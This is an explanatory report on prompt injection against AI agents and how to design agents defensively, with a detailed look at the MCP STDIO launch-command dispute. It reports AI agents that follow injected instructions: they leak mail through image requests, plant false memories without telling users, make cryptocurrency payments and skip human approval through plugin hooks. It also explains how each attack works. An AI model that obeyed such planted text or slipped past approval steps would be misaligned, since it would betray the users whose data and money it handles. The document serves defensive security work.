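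This is a vendor's claim, and outsiders cannot easily check it because Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. Rein says that it reported the flaws on 13 March 2026 and that the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July. Rein uses the case to argue that filters around a model are not enough because they have no access to the tool calls that follow. That argument is sound even if some details of the case are wrong.

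Adding the chat filter to the search field would close this gap, but the next feature might open another. Putting the main check at the tool call is more reliable because every path goes through it. Shoppers don't need to run code on the retailer's servers, so the software can refuse such a call whether the text behind it came from the chat, the search field or a website.

Unchecked input may be a click rather than text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, in July 2026. The extension started any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, without verifying that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. The attacker first had to get a hostile extension into the user's browser, which is harder than sending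 an email. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The fix is to make the extension verify that each click comes from the user.

### The agent runs content before the safety check finishes

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can write and run code, so it can work out how to open a file that a user receives in an awkward format. But when it tries to decode content from an outsider, it may end up running that content.

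TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security research team Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent. Manus correctly flagged an email containing a hidden instruction, but the researchers concluded from its response that the agent had begun to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it. They then sent a simple script in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the script on its server while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards.

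The test showed that an outsider could run code in the agent's environment. The script performed only a basic operation, so the test did not show that anyone could steal a particular user's data. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it is no longer exploitable.

The most obvious repair is for the software to hold back any action until the check has returned a result, and to refuse the action if the check fails or takes too long. A classifier may be unable to judge content that is still encoded, but a decoder that can only convert text, not execute it, would let the check see the content safely. If the agent has to run unfamiliar code, the builder can use an isolated environment with no access tokens or network connection, where a mistake by the classifier would do much less damage.

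Manus also had a tool that could open part of the agent's machine to the internet without human approval, as Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes. An attacker could use injected text to make the agent expose the code editor running on that machine and send them the password. A warning that appears after such a tool has run is of little use.

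### Outside text can change lasting memory

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its standing instructions and its notes about the user in text files, so the user doesn't have to repeat the same explanations every day. It loads the most important files at the start of every session, and it edits its files with the same tools it uses for other work. If the agent also reads incoming mail, a stranger may be able to influence what it remembers by sending an email.

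In July 2026, researchers published MemGhost, a system that writes emails to plant false memories in AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), they counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, did not mention it to the user and later gave an answer influenced by it. In one of their 56 new test cases, the false memory was a higher daily limit for the user's bank transfers.

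MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when the agent was working in the background. Against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4%. The rates were generally lower when the user could see the agent's replies, and crude versions of the attack mostly failed. All the runs took place in a laboratory setting and began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not test whether a spam filter would have stopped it.

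Memory also weakens a defence based on the lethal trifecta. Suppose the mail assistant reads Dana's mail in a session that has no access to company files. The session looks safe because there is nothing confidential to steal. But if the assistant saves a note based on the mail, a session with full access to the files will load it several days later. All three parts of the trifecta are then present, even though no session that read outside mail also had access to the files.

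When an agent stores untrusted text in its memory, the harm may not appear until later, which makes the problem difficult to detect. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others waited for a particular trigger. Both kinds could pass tests that examined one step at a time, because the harm appeared only in later interactions. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint has described the same risk for web pages, where hidden text can become a "fact" that the agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task.

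The software can fix this by storing each memory's origin along with its content. A note based on Dana's mail would then get no more trust than the mail itself, however many sessions have passed. The software can also require the user's confirmation before a note based on outside text becomes permanent. In background mode, nobody is available to confirm it, so the note has to wait. Standing instructions need a stricter rule because they affect everything the agent does. An agent doesn't need to be able to change them while reading mail.

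### The product trusts other people's tool descriptions

A product can offer many more tools if outside suppliers write some of them. But each supplier then also writes its tool's description, which enters the prompt next to the developer's own instructions. The description can affect the model as soon as someone connects the tool, even if the model never calls it.

In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with a tool that appeared to do simple arithmetic. The tool's description contained instructions that the user did not see, which led an agent to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an argument. The tool provided two parts of the trifecta, the untrusted text and the outward channel, and the user's files provided the third, private data.

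Third-party plugins can pose a further risk because they may include code as well as text. The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which a malicious plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work) to bypass the step where a person approves each action. Injected text could then lead the agent to send out the user's files.

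A builder can repair the first problem by treating a tool's description as text from the supplier, not the developer. The person who approves a tool should be able to read the whole description, and the software should save a copy and ask for approval again if the supplier changes the description. For tools that handle private data, the developer can write the description instead. These measures don't make the tool's code safe. That depends on who wrote the code and what the host lets it access. Critics of the Model Context Protocol also object to how it launches commands and to poisoned registries, but tool descriptions would need this care under any standard.

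### Model output reaches a browser, shell or database unchecked

People like answers with formatting, links and pictures, and a coding agent is more useful if it can run commands. Developers may pass a model's output straight to a browser or a command line because it seems to come from their own product, even when outside text has influenced it.

Superhuman, a mail program with an AI assistant, had a fault of this kind in how it displayed answers. In the account Willison relays in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the user asked for a summary of recent mail. An untrusted email led the assistant to submit content from dozens of other messages, some containing financial, legal or medical information, to an attacker's Google Form. The program allowed images from only certain domains, but these included docs.google.com, where Google Forms stores any data that arrive in an image request to a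 form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix.

EchoLeak got past a list of approved sites in a similar way. In both products, the developer had approved a domain because a reputable company owned it. Reputable ownership doesn't prevent a leak if an outsider can read the data the domain receives, either directly or through a service that forwards it. The safest fix is not to load remote images in answers. If the product needs images, its own server can supply them from fixed addresses that the model can't alter.

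On the command line, commands that seem too minor to check can be a risk. The Hacker News reports a critical flaw that Pillar Security described in Cursor, a code editor with an agent. Cursor implicitly trusted some commands built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. An attacker could use injected text to run these commands and change settings that other programs read. The altered settings could then make a familiar command run the attacker's code when the user approved it. A builder can prevent this by requiring approval for every command outside a short list and by giving each approved command a clean set of settings.

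An agent can make an old database bug more dangerous. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* discusses a tool that connects agents to PostgreSQL databases. The tool had a read-only mode, but a way to bypass it had been public for more than a year, and the packaged version still contained the faulty code. Users had downloaded that version more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro argues that without an agent, text in a database row does nothing, and a person is unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. An agent reads the text and may then write a query that triggers the bug. Builders can avoid relying on the tool's read-only mode by connecting it through a database account that only has permission to read.

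### Which harms need no outward channel?

The lethal trifecta describes data theft. An outsider who wants to destroy something or get money needs only a way to put text into the prompt and a tool that can do the damage. If the mail assistant could also delete messages and pay invoices, its three outside sources and two dangerous tools would create 3 × 2 = 6 more attack routes. Closing every channel that sends data out would leave all six open. Meta's Rule of Two covers these attacks because it groups actions that change something with external communication.

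Researchers at Forcepoint found text on public web pages written for both purposes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one of the ten examples was meant to make coding agents delete files and directories. Another contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Less serious examples were instructions not to answer questions about a page, or to credit its content to a particular person and recommend him for consulting work. These last two can affect even an assistant that can only read and summarise.

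To limit the harm from deletions and payments, the builder has to restrict the action itself, for example with a spending limit, a delay or a recoverable copy. A spending limit caps the loss from each payment, but an attacker can still ask many agents for small amounts.

### How common are attacks outside the laboratory?

Researchers produced the cases described under the seven decisions, and none of the accounts identifies a victim. The cases are good evidence that the products were vulnerable, but they can't show how often criminals use the same faults. There is much less evidence about that.

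The broadest measurement comes from Google, which searched a public archive of the web for text aimed at AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). The archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Some of the text Google found was harmless, such as jokes that tell the model to change its tone. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though three months is too short a period to establish a trend. The report doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so we can't use it to calculate how likely an agent is to encounter one.

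Google's search focused on static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections, and left out social media. It also could not cover private mail or calendar invitations, through which attackers could exploit EchoLeak and the Gemini flaw. Forcepoint's smaller search relied partly on well-known phrases from earlier attacks, so it would tend to miss carefully worded text. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspects that some attackers share tools.

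Agents may ignore text planted to manipulate them. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes two live websites that tried to influence AI agents, at least one of which asked them for a small cryptocurrency payment. The security company Zscaler gave an agent browsing and payment tools in a test environment and ran it with 26 different models. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount requested, and Zscaler did not confirm that any agent outside the test had paid.

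Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% on 16 underground criminal forums that the company Bitsight monitored from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Discussion of AI in general rose by 45% on the same forums, so part of the increase reflects wider interest in AI. Forum posts also show what people are curious about, which may be very different from what they do.

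The clearest evidence of real attacks concerns fake tools. The same article describes FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malicious software. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills (add-on packages for agents). Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET has also seen a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. FakeGit supports the warning about trusting third-party tools, but malicious software can harm a computer without any prompt injection, so it would be a mistake to count these 800 repositories as injected prompts.

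People are planting hostile text for agents to read, and the amount on the open web has probably increased, but confirmed thefts through the design faults described here are hard to find in the public record. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed. EchoLeak would have looked to the user like a broken image, ShadowLeak could have left no trace on the customer's network, and MemGhost was designed to keep the agent's reply unremarkable. A lack of known victims is more reassuring when a vendor has searched full logs than when nobody could have noticed a theft.

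Builders also can't assume that attackers will stay as unambitious as most observed so far, because the potential reward is growing. According to a 2026 report by the security company Menlo, cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to their cloud storage and 20% to their financial accounts.

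## Is the architecture at fault, or the way it is used?

Companies with little else in common made the same few design decisions and ended up with the same kinds of leak. Critics conclude that the fault lies in an architecture these companies share, and that repairing one product at a time will not remove it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The design lets untrusted input reach a component with authority.
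2. Many builders inherit the design from a shared source.
3. Some of those builders will fail to repair it.
4. A safer design exists at an acceptable cost.

If all four claims are true, the maintainers of the shared source should change it instead of leaving the protection to each builder. The claim that a safer design exists is easy to overlook. If it is false, calling the architecture bad only describes a risk, and the practical choice is whether to use the technology for a given task.

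### Schneier's version

In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network sent its control signals along the same path as callers' voices. The security specialist Bruce Schneier compared prompt injection to this trick in his May 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until the 1980s, when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the control signals to a separate channel, so that whistling into the phone no longer affected the switch.

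Schneier argued that language models have the same weakness as old phone networks, which carried calls and control signals on the same channel, and that blocking individual attacks cannot remove it. But he noted that a phone call doesn't need to control the switch, whereas a language model is useful partly because the text it reads changes what it does. He expected a researcher to eventually find a way to separate data from instructions. Until then, builders might sometimes do better with a narrower tool, such as a vision model that can only read number plates instead of a general model to analyze traffic video.

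Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) extends the argument to agents. US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) for fighter pilots. An agent repeats a similar cycle, but outsiders can write what it observes. The essay proposes that an agent can have only two of three properties at once: speed, intelligence and security. A fast, smart agent has no time to verify its input, and making it secure means either checking everything slowly or limiting what it can do. In the essay's words, "Integrity isn't a feature you add; it's an architecture you choose." This trade-off is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements, and a builder needs to know how much speed or ability an agent would lose by being made secure.

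In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) divide an attack into seven steps, from getting text into the prompt to causing the final harm. They see no fix in current models, so they advise builders to assume that hostile text will get in and to block the later steps, for example by restricting what persists in memory and which actions the agent may take.

The argument's last premise fails for the language model itself, because nobody offers a general model that reliably separates instructions from data. The argument is still a good reason to restrict the product around the model, as David C also concluded for the NCSC. It may be stronger for shared, ordinary software, because the maintainers can change how it works. A 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol tested this version of the argument.

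### How a local tool server starts

An application can reach an MCP server over the network or run one on the same machine. For local servers, MCP has a mode called STDIO, short for standard input/output, the basic channels through which programs on one computer exchange text. The application's MCP client starts the server itself by running a command from its configuration. With the official Python software development kit (SDK), a developer might write:

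```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
```

This tells the client to run the file `myapp.py` with Python. The SDK passes the command to the operating system and then tries to communicate with the program that starts. If the program isn't an MCP server, the client reports an error, but the program has already run.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary on the dispute, criticises this as executing first and validating second. The order alone isn't a mistake, because a client can't exchange messages with a program that isn't running. To check a command before running it, the client would have to compare it with something it already knows, such as a list of approved servers.

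In the example, the developer has fixed the command, so outsiders can't influence it. The danger arises when a product fills in the command from outside input. Suppose the mail assistant runs on a company server and has a settings page where any employee can add a tool by typing a command. An employee could then run any program on that server with the assistant's permissions, which might include access to every colleague's mailbox. If the page doesn't require a login, anyone who can open it could do the same.

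This is command injection, which can happen without a language model. But if the agent can edit its own configuration, a stranger may be able to influence the command by placing a prompt injection in an email or web page that the model reads.

### What OX Security found

OX Security, which sells tools for finding weaknesses in code, published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* in April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the researchers first noticed that GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, let users supply the command for a local server. They suspected its adapter from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code. flyingpenguin reports that all ten official SDKs behave this way.

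| Finding | How OX obtained it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CVEs at first publication | Tested products and reported the faults | Whether the shared code or the product is to blame |
| Commands run on six live platforms | Studied each platform's code and supplied a server configuration | How many other platforms have the fault |
| Test package accepted by 9 of 11 registries | Submitted a harmless package to each | How many people would install a hostile one |
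| Over 7,000 exposed servers | Searched Shodan, an index of devices on the public internet | How many let an outsider choose the command |
| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | Extrapolated from the servers it found | Whether the hidden servers resemble the visible ones |

A CVE is an entry in a public register of software flaws. OX Security's first list used one CVE number for two products, but its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives them separate numbers, so there are ten in total. OX rated nine of the flaws critical and one high. At first publication, it listed three as patched, one as having only a warning, and six as reported. All ten entries are for individual products, not the protocol.

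The tests on live platforms are the strongest evidence, because those platforms had paying customers. Letta AI, a platform for agents with memory, offered only network connections in its interface, but the service also accepted STDIO configurations. Letta and DocsGPT, another affected platform, have since fixed their official services.

The registry test is good evidence of poor package review, which is a slightly different problem from the protocol's design. BDTechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that nine registries published the package without a security review, GitHub rejected it, and Cline did not respond. Someone who installs a server from a registry chooses to run a stranger's code, no matter how the client starts it. Better review would help with the current protocol and would still be needed with a different one.

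The larger totals deserve more caution. The estimate of 200,000 servers is about 27 times the Shodan count, which flyingpenguin gives as 7,374. diyhaven858's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, a reposted news article, describes the servers found as having STDIO active, which isn't enough to show that an outsider can set the command. OX wrote "up to 200,000", but BDTechTalks reported it as "more than 200,000".

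OX also cites over 150 million downloads, which flyingpenguin breaks down into 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These packages depend on one another, so a single installation can count more than once. The total is evidence that the code is popular, but it doesn't measure how many users are at risk.

OX has a commercial interest in these findings, since its announcement also advertises a product update that flags STDIO configurations in customers' code. That is a reason to check its broader claims, but it does not make the tests on individual products less convincing.

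### Why Anthropic and others call the behaviour expected

OX reported the behaviour to Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and recommended changes to the shared code. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to make the changes. Its fuller reasoning is public only through OX. According to ITPro, Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic said in another reply that launching a program is an explicit part of STDIO and called the design "a secure default". Anthropic later advised developers to use STDIO adapters with caution.

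The reply about approval makes sense for a desktop program whose owner sees and approves each server. It doesn't cover a web service that accepts commands from visitors, and it didn't hold for Windsurf, a code editor with an agent. OX found that text from a website could lead the agent to change Windsurf's MCP configuration, and the editor then started the new server without asking for approval. Other editors required at least one click, but OX says users could approve a change without knowing what was in it.

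Hirschberg (2026), in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, makes a stronger case for the defence. Ben Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which also sells security software. He accepts OX's individual findings but argues that its definition of the flaw covers much of the software that developers use every day:

- Git, which tracks changes to code, runs scripts called hooks at set points in its work.
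- npm, which installs JavaScript packages, can run a script that comes with a package.
- Jupyter, a tool for interactive programming, starts its language engines with commands from a configuration file almost identical to MCP's.

Hirschberg uses Git to distinguish a flaw from normal behavior. Git normally runs hooks, but a critical vulnerability in 2024 let a specially made repository write its own hook while a user was cloning it. The flaw was that outside input could reach the hook. By the same reasoning, if a product lets strangers set an MCP launch command, the flaw is in the product and not in the function that runs the command.

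He also compares the safeguards that apply before such commands run. MCP clients such as Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server and a restart, which he rates as medium protection. Some development containers run a command on the user's machine as soon as a folder opens, with no equivalent safeguard. This makes it hard to argue that MCP's design is unusually careless for a developer tool.

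Those standards may be too low, though. Hirschberg notes that the Shai-Hulud worm used npm's install scripts to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025. He rates npm's protection against such scripts as weak, and rates pnpm, a rival installer, as having stronger protection from version 10. This suggests that an old and familiar design can still improve.

Hirschberg agrees that agents have changed the problem. Developer tools that run commands from configuration files rely on a person reviewing the file first. An agent can now write the file after reading untrusted text, so he thinks all these tools need stronger safeguards, not just MCP. The criticism of Anthropic therefore applies to makers of other tools too, but that is hardly a reason to leave MCP unchanged.

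### Where did outside input reach the command?

The cases in OX's advisory come from four faults in products, and each product could have repaired its own.

| Fault | Examples | Repair in the product |
|---|---|---|
| People can enter any launch command | GPT Researcher, LangFlow, LiteLLM | Let them choose only from servers that the developer has defined |
| A filter limits the program but not its arguments | Flowise, Upsonic | Fix the arguments too |
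| The agent can edit its own configuration | Windsurf | Deny the agent write access, or show the user the exact change |
| The service accepts a connection type that its interface does not offer | DocsGPT, Letta | Refuse STDIO in the service's own code |

In each case, untrusted input could reach the launch command because the product connected the two. The SDK alone does not make that connection. A developer who sets a fixed launch command and protects the configuration does not have this particular weakness, although OX calls the behaviour an architectural flaw.

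How a product is deployed can also matter. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, was meant for local use, but OX found 915 copies that anyone could reach over the internet and add a server to without a real login. The people who put LangFlow online made the exposure worse, but a settings page that can run commands should require a login in any case.

Some vendors rejected OX's reports because their services are meant to run users' code in an isolated environment. OX concedes that isolation can protect other customers' data but says an attacker could still use the computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency. That is a real problem, but vendors can address it by limiting computing time, without any change to MCP.

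### Can every builder make the repair?

There is good evidence that developers inherit the behaviour of the official launch function. LangChain's adapter and FastMCP both use that function and keep its behaviour, so a developer may depend on it without seeing it. OX itself needed several steps to find the source. OX argues that many of these developers aren't security engineers, and that AI coding tools now help people with even less training to build such products.

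OX counts more than 200 affected open-source projects. Suppose 200 projects each have to validate the input themselves, and each does so correctly with probability 0.95. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 projects will fail. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none fails is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

For an even chance that all 200 succeed, each would need a success probability of about 99.65%, or roughly one failure in 290.

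The 95% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often developers get this right. The average is ten failures whether or not the projects are independent, but the chance of no failures does depend on independence. If many developers copy one another's code, they will all be protected or all be exposed, depending on whether the check they share is good.

A safer default reduces the number of projects that need their own check. If the SDK protected every project by default and developers opted out in 20 of the 200, on average one of those 20 would fail, and the chance that none failed would be about 36%. Better defaults reduced SQL injection in much the same way.

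Builders who know about the STDIO risk can still fail to prevent it. Flowise's developers, for example, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, yet OX Security got past these checks because an allowed program could run other commands through its arguments. But LiteLLM and Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, issued patches, so builders can repair the fault once they know exactly where it is. The premise only requires that some builders fail, and the evidence supports that.

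This calculation alone doesn't prove that the shared code should change. It applies equally to Python's functions for running commands, which would be much less useful if they blocked them. But a developer who calls one of those functions presumably knows what it does, whereas someone who adds a tool through an MCP framework may think they are only making a connection. The case for a visible warning is therefore stronger for MCP frameworks.

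### What would OX's fixes change?

OX proposed several changes to Anthropic. No published account reports a test of them, so how much protection they would give and what drawbacks they would have are open to debate.

An allowlist would let the SDK run only approved programs. Flowise's and Upsonic's lists failed because they permitted programs such as npx, a package tool whose purpose, as Hirschberg points out, is to run arbitrary packages. Blocking such programs would stop many legitimate servers from starting, so a secure list would have to specify the complete command, including its arguments.

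In manifest-only launching, the developer defines each server in a fixed file, called a manifest, and the product accepts only a server's name. The mail assistant's settings page could then offer "company files" or "calendar" but have no field for a command. This would have prevented most of the faults OX found on web services. It would not suit products whose users expect to connect servers they have written themselves, unless those users could edit the manifest. If an agent could edit it too, the Windsurf problem would return.

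The explicit opt-in is a setting whose name makes clear to developers that they are allowing arbitrary commands. OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan told BDTechTalks that MCP could block such commands by default and remain useful, because developers could still enable them. However, the SDK receives only text, so it can't distinguish "python" written in the code by a developer from "python" typed into a form by a stranger.

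The SDK could require the setting for every local server, but existing products would then stop working until their developers added it, and many developers might add it without thinking. If the SDK required it only for commands that vary, it would rely on developers to declare which commands those are. The setting would still be somewhat useful, because reviewers and automated tools could search for it.

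OX also proposed that registries require signed manifests from developers with verified identities. This addresses hostile packages, which the launch restrictions would mostly miss because an ordinary, approved command can start a hostile server. GitHub's rejection of the test package suggests that registries can check submissions. The requirement would mean more work for registries and less freedom for anonymous contributors.

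Hirschberg proposes another fix, based on direnv, a tool that loads settings when a developer enters a folder. direnv ties the user's approval to a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. Any edit changes the hash, so the tool asks for approval again. The same check would have stopped Windsurf from silently using a configuration that its agent had just changed. It would do little to protect an open settings page, where the attacker could approve the command.

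MCPProxy (2026), a vendor's blog, argues in Anthropic's defense that the company can't remove the risk without replacing STDIO, which would break the hundreds of servers that depend on it. This is a fair objection to removing local launching altogether, but manifests and opt-ins would keep STDIO and only restrict how clients choose the command. Some applications would have to change, but most servers could probably stay as they are.

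The case for changing the shared code is therefore strongest for web services, which rarely need to accept a launch command from a visitor. It is weaker for a programmer's own machine, where running new commands is part of the job. A sensible compromise would make manifests the normal method and keep arbitrary commands as a clearly labelled option. Builders would still have to protect the manifest, but the SDK's maintainers would no longer leave the whole choice to them.

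### Did the July 2026 specification settle the dispute?

The MCP project released a new version of the standard on 28 July 2026. The main change is to how clients and servers communicate once a server is running. Previously, a client and server began by exchanging messages, called a handshake, and a network server could then identify the client by a session number. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer.

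This also removes a security risk, because an attacker who obtained a session number could impersonate its owner. *The New MCP Specification*, which Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri wrote before the final release, lists stricter login rules and limits on unsolicited requests from servers as other improvements. All three work for Akamai, which sells security services. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing credentials from one authorisation server with another.

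However, some of the work has moved to builders. A server that needs to keep track of a task can give the client a record of it, which the client returns later. Suppose the mail assistant prepares a message to Dana and waits for the employee's approval. The record might contain the file and the recipient. If the server accepts the returned record without checking it, someone who can alter the record could change the recipient, and someone who can guess its identifier might take over a colleague's request.

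The server can prevent this by signing the record cryptographically and checking that it belongs to the current user. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the specification warns developers to verify such records but does not prescribe a method, so many developers will write their own checks. The calculation for 200 projects applies here too. Developers also have to distrust the descriptive data that clients attach to requests. If a client claims to be an administrator, the server needs to verify that claim.

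The new version does not appear to settle the STDIO dispute. Zavodchik and colleagues list no restriction on launch commands among its improvements. Removing the handshake makes no difference, because a local server has to start before it can receive a message. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) summarises version 2.3.0 of the Python SDK, from 2 October, as mostly fixes, with changes to network connections and login. It mentions no new limit on launch commands. Builders should assume they still have to control the command themselves unless their SDK's documentation says otherwise.

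The release weakens the objection that a safer default would be too disruptive. Real Python (2026) called July the most disruptive month for MCP since its launch, as version 2.0 of the Python SDK came out on the same day as the specification. But the project made these changes gradually. Model Context Protocol (2026) assured developers that existing clients and servers would keep working on the release date, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports a 12-month transition period for older versions. The maintainers could introduce manifests the same way, with one version of the SDK warning about undeclared commands and a later one refusing to run them.

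## How can an agent be built so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

Safer launch commands would protect the computer running the mail assistant, but Dana's mail would still enter the prompt of a model that can search all the employee's files. Under the rule that David C relays, the model would have only Dana's privileges once it read her mail. That is safe, but the employee's request would fail.

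*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less restrictive rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. Under this rule, the assistant may keep its file search, provided that Dana's mail can't make it use the search harmfully. The rule also covers the agent's answers, because a link in one could leak data.

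Willison (2025) assumes that anyone who can add text to a prompt completely controls the output, including any tool calls. Most injected text gives an attacker less control than that, but builders who make this assumption don't have to estimate how much. An employee's access token is not a safeguard either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take, so a company must also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

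### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this thinking into a check that a developer can apply to a whole product. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a message or paying an invoice. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session, and a new session starts with an empty prompt. If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent must not work on its own, and Meta requires at least a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

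Meta's main example, Email-Bot, is much like the mail assistant. The table applies its three permitted pairs to the request about Dana.

| Pair kept | What Email-Bot gives up | Result for the request about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Mail from senders it has no reason to trust | Works only if the employee counts Dana as trusted |
| A and C | Real private data, for example by running in a test environment | Fails, because the file is private |
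| A and B | Sending freely; it may write only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Works if Dana is on the list or the employee checks the draft |

Trusting messages from Dana is risky because somebody else may be using her account. Letting the assistant send only to trusted recipients, including Dana, stops it from sending the payroll to a stranger, but it could still send the payroll to her. The employee would therefore need to see both the attachment and the address before the message goes out.

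Combining A and C without B is acceptable only if B includes every system where a change would matter. Otherwise, an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta's example of this pair is a research assistant that fills in web forms. It runs its browser in an isolated environment with none of the user's logins. If the user logged it in to a bank, it would have all three properties.

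An agent may also change pairs during a session. It can start on the open web with A and C, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the web text is still in the prompt and restoring communication would give the agent all three. A new session has a similar limit if the agent loads notes it wrote while reading outside text, since those notes can carry the text's influence forward.

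Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the rule's inclusion of state changes, which his lethal trifecta leaves out. He considers the rule the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against injection. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also fits poorly with agents that work in the background, because nobody is there to approve their actions.

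### Choosing actions before reading the data

Developers can use the Rule of Two to recognize when an agent has too much power, but the mail assistant needs all three properties to do its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that keep untrusted data from influencing an agent's choice of actions. In one, the model writes a program that software then runs under rules.

In the simplest pattern, the action selector, the model receives the user's request and picks from a list of actions that the developer wrote in advance, some of which may have blanks to fill in. The results of those actions never go back to the model. A customer-service assistant might offer a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. Text in a product review can't influence the choice because it never reaches the model. A hostile customer can still get the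 model to pick a different action, so every action on the list has to be safe for that customer to use.

The drawback of this design is that the model can't do anything that depends on what it finds. A mail assistant of this kind could open Dana's mail on the employee's screen, but it couldn't work out which file she wants. The developer also has to foresee every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant for organising files would lose most of the benefit of a language model, because the developer would have to write the search commands that the model was meant to replace.

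In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model can read the results of its tool calls. It plans those calls from the user's request before it sees any outside data, and the software refuses any call that isn't in the plan. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, John Doe. The plan contains one call that reads the calendar and one that sends a message to John's address. Instructions injected into a calendar entry can change the body of the message, but they can't change the address or add another call.

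The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. If a plan for organising files only permits searching and moving, injected text could still lead the agent to move a confidential file to a public network drive. The pattern also rules out tasks whose next step depends on an earlier result. A database assistant, for example, can't decide to run another query after seeing the result of the one it planned.

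### Reading each document separately

In the map-reduce pattern, the software gives each document to a separate run of a model that has no tools. Each run may return only a restricted value, such as yes or no, a number or a category. A second step combines the values, using either ordinary code or a model that has tools but receives only those values.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to an agent that collects the month's invoices and mails them to the accounts department. Each run checks whether a single file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could do the same with a fake invoice. The file can't make the agent open other files or change the recipient.

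The pattern works particularly well for public reviews. Suppose each run turns one review into a score from 1 to 5, and ordinary code averages 200 scores. One hostile review can move the average by at most 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02 points. If one prompt contained all 200 reviews, that same review might determine the whole answer. But even with separate runs, 50 hostile reviews could move the average by a full point, and if a product had only three reviews, a single hostile one could move it by about 1.3 points.

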